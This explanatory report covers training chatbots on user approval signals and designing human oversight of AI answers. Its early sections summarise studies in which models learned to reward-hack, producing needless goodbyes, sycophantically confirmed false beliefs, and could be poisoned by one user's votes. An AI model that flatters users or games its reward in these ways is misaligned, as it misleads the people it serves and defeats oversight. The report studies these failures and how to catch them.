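Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can give a reply a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got a heart, so the researchers collected extra examples until a tenth of their million training conversations had one.

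The researchers then trained three versions of a larger model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), based on expert raters' judgments. The reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions and tested each on at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
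|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight and by 28 percent with the higher one, though the smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. Helpfulness fell by about 4 and 16 percent, respectively. The helpfulness score is a reward model's estimate and so only an indirect measure of how useful the replies were, but it reflects the standards of people whose job was to judge them.

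The increase in goodbyes shows how training on approval can go wrong even when every user is sincere. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the main model learned to produce them. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight replied to every message with a goodbye, even when the user had typed gibberish. Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

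The hearts carried little information about accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### What people approve in conversations with Claude

Meta measured how people reacted to a changed model, whereas a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined what kinds of conversation people already approve of. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could disempower the user. The study defines these as conversations in which the user might come to believe something false, leave moral judgments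 to the AI, or let it make personal decisions that she would normally make according to her own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential for "reality distortion", in which the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. In most conversations with moderate or severe distortion, the AI sycophantically agreed with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was less common. Counting moderate cases, the rate of potential disempowerment was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software.

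The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This held for false beliefs, moral judgments and personal decisions.

Ratings were below average when users showed signs of regretting that they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgments, but above average when there were signs that users had adopted a false belief. Someone who believes a falsehood doesn't recognise the harm, and so has no reason to vote it down.

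This evidence is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and a rating might reflect another part of the conversation. The people who rate conversations are also self-selected, and their mix may change. For example, the share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose during the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the model or its users had changed. Perhaps people had fewer plain failures to complain about as the models improved, so other problems made up more of the ratings.

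The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on, using one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the reward model choose among the answers. Its choices did not reduce the share of disempowering replies, but did not increase it much either. The reward model therefore avoided most of the bias in the raw ratings, at least on these artificial prompts. The AI model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which makes small effects hard to detect.

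### The case for training on votes

Developers have good reasons to use votes despite these problems. Paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may not want what users want. Votes come from the people who use the product, cost almost nothing to collect, and keep arriving as people ask about new things. OpenAI considers votes often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

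Votes can also help developers predict how users will react. Meta's reward model scored ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match) with the changes in hearts when Meta tested those versions on real users. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores to block versions that users would like less, alongside checks on factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety, because the scores mainly capture a positive tone. Without those checks, such forecasts might well have favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o, since the people who tried it liked it.

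The benefits office could get some of the same value. If caseworkers voted down long answers, the software company could train the model to be brief. That would be reasonable, because caseworkers know best how much they have time to read. But votes can't settle the income limit, because the regulations set it regardless of what caseworkers prefer.

### Do the safeguards work?

Mixing rewards is the most common safeguard, but it has given only partial protection. Meta kept rewarding helpfulness and safety, but helpfulness still fell as the weight on hearts rose. With the lower weight, the loss was small and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, so careful tuning helps. OpenAI had also mixed several rewards before April 2025, but it says the balance failed when it added new ones. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for hearts only if its reply is also helpful enough, so that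 a needless goodbye would earn nothing, but they left this for future work.

A more direct safeguard is to reward a model for avoiding sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores to train GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying ones.

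These reductions are large, and the trials with real users make it less likely that the model had simply learned to pass a test. But they were measured using OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy. If the company used similar scoring in training and testing, the model may have learned to avoid only the forms of flattery that the scoring detects. The trial figures are also averages over a random sample of replies, which could hide behaviour that affects only a few users, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

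OpenAI has since extended its testing to conversations with people in distress. In October 2025, it reported that an update to ChatGPT, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The experts know which replies are likely to help someone in distress, a judgment that could not be obtained from a distressed user's vote.

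Safeguards against flattery also do little to protect against users who vote dishonestly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user's votes could plant a false claim in a model trained on feedback.

Another proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. They have not tested their version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

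The software would also need a record of which beliefs are false. A developer can provide one for training questions with known answers, such as the income limit in a regulation that someone has checked. For most conversations that users vote on, nobody has established the right answer, so the software cannot determine whether a model that agreed with a caseworker deserved the penalty or the thumbs-up.

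## How can feedback be made part of oversight, and how can that be tested?

A caseworker can vote on the AI's answer about the income limit without looking the limit up, so her vote can't settle whether it is €1,200 or €1,400. But the vote can alert somebody who has the regulations, the time to read them and the authority to correct the answer. If the benefits office bases its oversight on these alerts, it needs to test how many errors still get through, because the law sets no minimum share of errors that must be caught.

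### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
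- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight.

The table applies the conditions to a caseworker who votes and to a specialist whom the office has named as reviewer.

| | Caseworker who votes | Named reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Weak, because her vote only changes a score | Strong, if she can withdraw an answer immediately |
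| Epistemic access | Good if she knows the rule, but she may not know what her vote does | Good, if she has the regulations, the reason for the complaint and the affected cases |
| Self-control | Weaker when she is tired or distracted between appointments | Good, if the office protects her time and limits her workload |
| Fitting intentions | Mixed, because she also wants to finish the case | Good, if her manager values the errors she finds and not just her speed |

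The caseworker's biggest problem is causal power. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power because they only seem to let a person influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores people's interventions by default. If the office only logs votes, a thumbs-down is a pseudo-option for anyone trying to stop colleagues from using the €1,200 figure.

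The caseworker also has a role conflict, because she uses the answer to decide an application and checking it slows her down. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and guard against unfairness. Giving the checking to a separate reviewer removes the conflict, but the reviewer then needs caseworkers to report problems they see in real cases.

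According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The office can therefore check whether it would be fair to blame a caseworker for a wrong answer staying in the store. If it would be unfair, she probably lacked the power, knowledge or control that oversight requires.

An office can use the four conditions to help decide what to build, but not to predict how many errors a reviewer will catch, because they come from conceptual analysis. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough.

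### From a flag to a corrected answer

A working process begins when a caseworker flags the answer and gives a reason. The form could ask what kind of problem she sees, what the correct figure is, and which paragraph of the regulations contains it. She should be able to leave the last two fields blank, because people sometimes suspect an error before they can prove it.

The software suspends the answer after this one flag, without waiting for other caseworkers to agree. Anyone who asks the same question sees a link to the regulations and a notice that the answer is under review.

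Suspending flagged answers causes disruption, because many flags will be mistaken. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers checked at the EduPanel experts' rates, caseworkers would flag 44 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. The office can reduce the disruption by suspending answers only for suspected errors of fact, not for complaints about length or tone. It can also set a deadline for review, such as one working day.

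Next, the specialist checks the answer against the regulations. At ten minutes each, 134 flags would take her about 22 hours, so the office has to schedule time for this. She also needs the authority to withdraw an answer without asking a manager and to stop the tool if the same error appears in many answers. The guide by the Spanish agency AESIA calls for a way to deactivate a system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy. The office would also need a fallback, which here means having caseworkers look up the rules themselves.

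If the flag is right, the specialist corrects or withdraws the answer and looks for the same error elsewhere. If the flag is wrong, she restores the answer. In both cases she tells the caseworker what she decided, which gives people a reason to keep flagging.

The office must then trace the decisions that relied on the answer, using the software's record of who opened it and for which application. Suppose caseworkers opened the €1,200 answer in 60 cases and refused nine of those applicants. If three of the nine earned between €1,200 and €1,400, the specialist can reopen those three cases without waiting for an appeal.

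Finally, the office records the original answer, the flag, the specialist's decision, her reasons and the time each step took. She should give reasons whether she keeps or withdraws the answer. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may avoid overriding it. Requiring the same paperwork for both choices removes that incentive to leave a doubtful answer alone.

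### Making votes more informative

The office can also improve the votes it collects, for example by hiding an answer's score until a caseworker has voted. Sterz and colleagues explain that a number seen early can act as an anchor, leading people to pay more attention to information consistent with it. They give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and becomes more likely to conclude that the defendant is high-risk. One remedy they discuss is to show people the system's output only after they have formed their own view.

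The office can hide an answer's score and earlier votes, but not the answer, because caseworkers open the store when they need an answer. Caseworkers may still guess the score from the answer's position in the list, and hiding a low score can remove a useful warning. The office could keep explicit warnings on doubtful answers and accept that votes on those answers will be less independent.

A second measure is to count an upvote only if the caseworker has checked the answer, for instance by requiring her to cite the paragraph she compared it with. Suppose caseworkers who haven't checked approve 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, while those who have checked also approve 90 percent of right answers but only 20 percent of wrong ones. By the odds rule described earlier, an unchecked upvote multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.125, and a checked one multiplies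 them by 4.5. It would take about 13 unchecked upvotes to raise the odds as much as one checked upvote. These rates are invented, and some people will cite a paragraph they haven't read, but the office would lose little by ignoring unchecked upvotes.

The third measure is to review a random sample of answers that nobody flagged. Without this review, the office learns only about the errors its staff noticed. In the example of 1,000 answers, 866 have no flag. If the specialist checks 100 of these at random and finds six errors, the estimate for all 866 is about 52 errors. Caseworkers flagged 44 errors, so they caught an estimated 44 out of 96, or 46 percent.

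The estimate is rough because six is a small number, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 65 percent. But the sample takes the specialist only about 17 hours to check, at ten minutes an answer, and it measures real errors in the live store.

### Helping people to report problems

An office might also use AI to help caseworkers write their flags. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment on reporting illegal posts that the way such help is presented matters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, people who report illegal content must explain why they think it is illegal. Most users don't know the law well enough to do this easily.

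The researchers analysed results from 450 people recruited in Germany. Each participant looked through a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. They had to report the illegal posts, choose the legal provision that applied and explain their choice. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI, the help was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

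| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Seeing both sides made people much less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. It helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, an error similar to the €1,200 limit. The arguments in the second group leaned towards the wrong provision, so participants had to resist some misleading advice. But some of the remaining provisions had only minimal or placeholder arguments, which may have made it easier to narrow the choice.

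Whether this design improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take the percentages at face value and the AI is right 90 percent of the time, people shown one suggestion would be correct in 82.6 percent of cases and people shown both sides in 81.2 percent. Showing both sides becomes more accurate once the AI is wrong more than about 14 percent of the time. But the small advantage of a single suggestion when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it is, showing both sides is more accurate at any error rate, though it takes half a minute longer.

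The arguments did not reliably improve people's explanations. Two trained annotators rated the explanations for coverage of the legal elements, depth and other qualities, and found no reliable difference among the three groups. People did not choose more proportionate penalties either. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 91.7 percent of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5 percent of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could also be due to chance.

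This supports giving the benefits office a flag form that shows passages from the regulations for and against the stored answer. The specialist should still check the regulations herself, because a caseworker who correctly spots an error may explain it badly.

### Testing with planted errors

The office can test whether the whole process works by planting errors and counting how many it catches. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a system is set to produce some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on it too much. In AESIA's financial-aid example, the system suggests an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official must notice the error, mark it and enter the right amount.

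AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because planting an error in a live system could cause a real error. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. Such training may also improve oversight, since Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's errors became better at identifying them.

The benefits office could copy its store and select 500 answers that a specialist has already checked. It would then put a known error into 50 of them and ask caseworkers to decide invented applications with the help of the copied store. They would know that it was a test but not how many errors it contained or where. The office would measure four things:

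- the catch rate for the 50 planted errors;
- the false-alarm rate for the 450 correct answers;
- the time to withdrawal, from when a caseworker first opens a wrong answer until nobody can use it;
- the recurrence rate, which is the share of corrected errors that later reappear in a copy or in the model's reply to a reworded question.

Suppose caseworkers flag 22 of the 50 errors, a catch rate of 44 percent. Another 50 errors would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

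(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.44), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is (0.478 ± 0.143) / 1.077, or about 31 to 58 percent. The office can conclude that its staff miss many errors, but it can't tell whether they catch about a third of the errors or more than half.

If caseworkers also flag 45 of the 450 correct answers, the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, with an interval of about 8 to 13 percent. This estimate is more precise than the one for wrong answers because the test contains more correct answers.

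A test of this size can reveal a serious weakness but not a modest improvement. Suppose the office redesigns the flag form, and caseworkers catch 30 of 50 errors, or 60 percent, in a second test. The 95 percent confidence interval for the apparent 16-point gain runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 35. To measure a catch rate near 44 percent to within 5 points, the office would need about 380 planted errors.

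These calculations treat each error as a separate observation. If five caseworkers each looked at the same ten errors, the office would have 50 judgments but much less information than 50 different errors would give, because if one caseworker misses an error, the others probably will too.

The office should also count every planted error when it reports the later steps. If the specialist withdraws 18 of the 22 flagged answers within a working day, she has dealt promptly with 82 percent of flags, but the whole process has removed only 18 of the 50 planted errors, or 36 percent, in that time. The average time to withdrawal would also look too good if it left out the 28 errors nobody flagged.

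The test could make caseworkers look more careful than they are. They will probably pay closer attention than usual if they know they are being tested. Errors may also be more common in the test than at work, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The example uses one error in ten answers, which matches an assistant that is 90 percent accurate. If only 2 percent of the real answers were wrong, a test with the same error rate would need 2,500 answers to include 50 errors.

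The test's designers can also plant only the kinds of error they think of. Past mistakes from the live store are a good source of errors to plant, and the random sample of unflagged answers can reveal kinds that nobody expected.

### Checklists, experiments and the draft standard

Regulators will have to decide what evidence of oversight to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that overseers have been trained and that there is a stop button. An experiment would measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene when they should.

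A checklist like the EDPS one described earlier takes little effort to complete and can reveal obvious gaps, such as an office that has assigned oversight to nobody. But the benefits office could tick every box and still have a catch rate of 44 percent. Langer and colleagues also worry that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible one.

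Experiments address this problem directly, but Langer and colleagues point out that experiments require money and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. For some risks, such as unfairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment where a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

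Experiments are easier than this suggests for a store of benefits rules, because the right answers are already in the regulations. A test with 50 planted errors might take a few days of staff time. It would also make automation bias easier to prove, a difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier raise. The office could use a checklist every year and repeat the planted-error test whenever the provider makes a major change to the model.

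AESIA's guide already combines the two to some extent, since it lists documents that providers and deployers can prepare and recommends the forced-error mode. However, its section on that mode gives no pass mark, so an organisation that did poorly on the test could still be unsure whether it had complied.

A European standard may eventually give more detail. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In December 2025, AESIA referred readers to a draft, prEN 18229-1, that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The draft still covered all three in February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

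The standards bodies have since divided up this material, and the May 2026 version of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. It includes sections on which events a system should log to support monitoring by providers and deployers. Those logs could help an office trace the cases that relied on a wrong answer. The document is a draft and not yet a European Standard.

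Human oversight is now covered in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The table of contents lists sections on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Judging by these headings, a process that starts with a caseworker's flag might fit the first or second category, but a vote that nobody receives would be hard to place in any of them.

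The oversight standard will probably miss the standards bodies' own deadline. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). But the oversight standard could still arrive before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 if it moves as fast as a related standard on quality management. The consultation on that related standard closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, yet Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed it as published by July. At that pace, the oversight standard would be ready in spring 2027.

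### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Even a well-designed review process might do harm if it reassures people about a system the office should not use at all. Green (2021) makes this objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He finds that people usually can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, agencies and software companies can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

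The objection applies especially to user feedback. A feedback button costs little, and the office could tell the public that "our staff check the AI" because caseworkers can vote. If an applicant then lost her benefits over the €1,200 limit, a manager could ask why nobody had flagged it. Naming a specialist as the reviewer doesn't solve this, because she could be blamed for errors she had no time to find.

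Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. Second, it must publish the justification and obtain approval after public review before using the algorithm. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person checking.

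There is some reason for more optimism about people's abilities. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but cite cases in which human operators did spot automated systems' errors. Green was also writing about tools such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. A caseworker can look up an income limit, so his first claim is less convincing for a store of checkable rules than for a system that makes predictions about people.

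His second claim still stands, but planted-error tests can partly answer it by supplying the kind of evidence he asks for. The office would have to run them before launch and decide in advance what result would lead it to reject the system. For example, it might require that caseworkers and the specialist together remove 80 percent of planted errors within a day. If they removed only 36 percent, the office would have to improve the process or do without the store. If the office picked the threshold after seeing the result, the test could become another way to justify a decision it had already made.

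The records can also protect the reviewer from unfair blame. If they show that she received 134 flags in a week when she had time for 60, the responsibility lies with whoever set her workload.

### Can review keep up with the volume?

AI can produce answers much faster than people can check them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on AI agents that work across organisations, calls the result "oversight saturation". Reviewers who face constant requests for approval get tired and start to approve them by reflex. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to judge the outputs, and both problems can go unnoticed until something fails.

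Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as a simple condition. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time each one takes and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If the condition fails, reviewers must skip some outputs or rush through them. Naito cites research on patent examiners in support. After promotions that reduced the time they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

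Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. Suppose the specialist receives 120 flags a week and spends ten minutes on each, which takes 20 of the 30 hours she has for review. If the number of flags grows by 30 percent a year, she will run out of time in about a year and a half. By Naito's formula, doubling the review time would postpone this by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, and if the workload stops growing, she won't run out of time.

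Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. The limit would depend on features software can count, such as a document's length and number of references, so nobody would have to judge the content first. The argument is theoretical, and Naito acknowledges that the formula is an uncalibrated hypothesis. In simulations with assumed figures, the proposal postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, so Naito regards it as a way to gain time.

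This objection is weaker for the benefits office than for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. Naito excludes cases such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload. The benefits office similarly decides what its software may add to the store. The objection is stronger for a public store that accepts notes from any organisation's agents.

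Stored answers also have an advantage over one-off decisions, because one review can protect everyone who uses the answer later. If caseworkers read the income-limit answer 500 times a year, ten minutes of the specialist's time covers all 500 readings. She can first review the answers read most often and those that could lead to a refusal.

AI could help choose which answers the specialist sees. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this can make oversight easier by leaving fewer cases for a person. Naito objects that somebody must then verify that AI, and that approval based on an unverified checker certifies outputs nobody has reviewed. The office can measure this risk in the planted-error test by recording how many of the 50 errors the AI fails to send to the specialist. If it misses 20, even a perfect reviewer could catch only 30 unless caseworkers flagged the rest.

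If the workload still grows too large, the office can limit how many new answers enter the store each week. Caseworkers would then have to look up the regulations for some questions, which takes longer but doesn't add to the specialist's queue.
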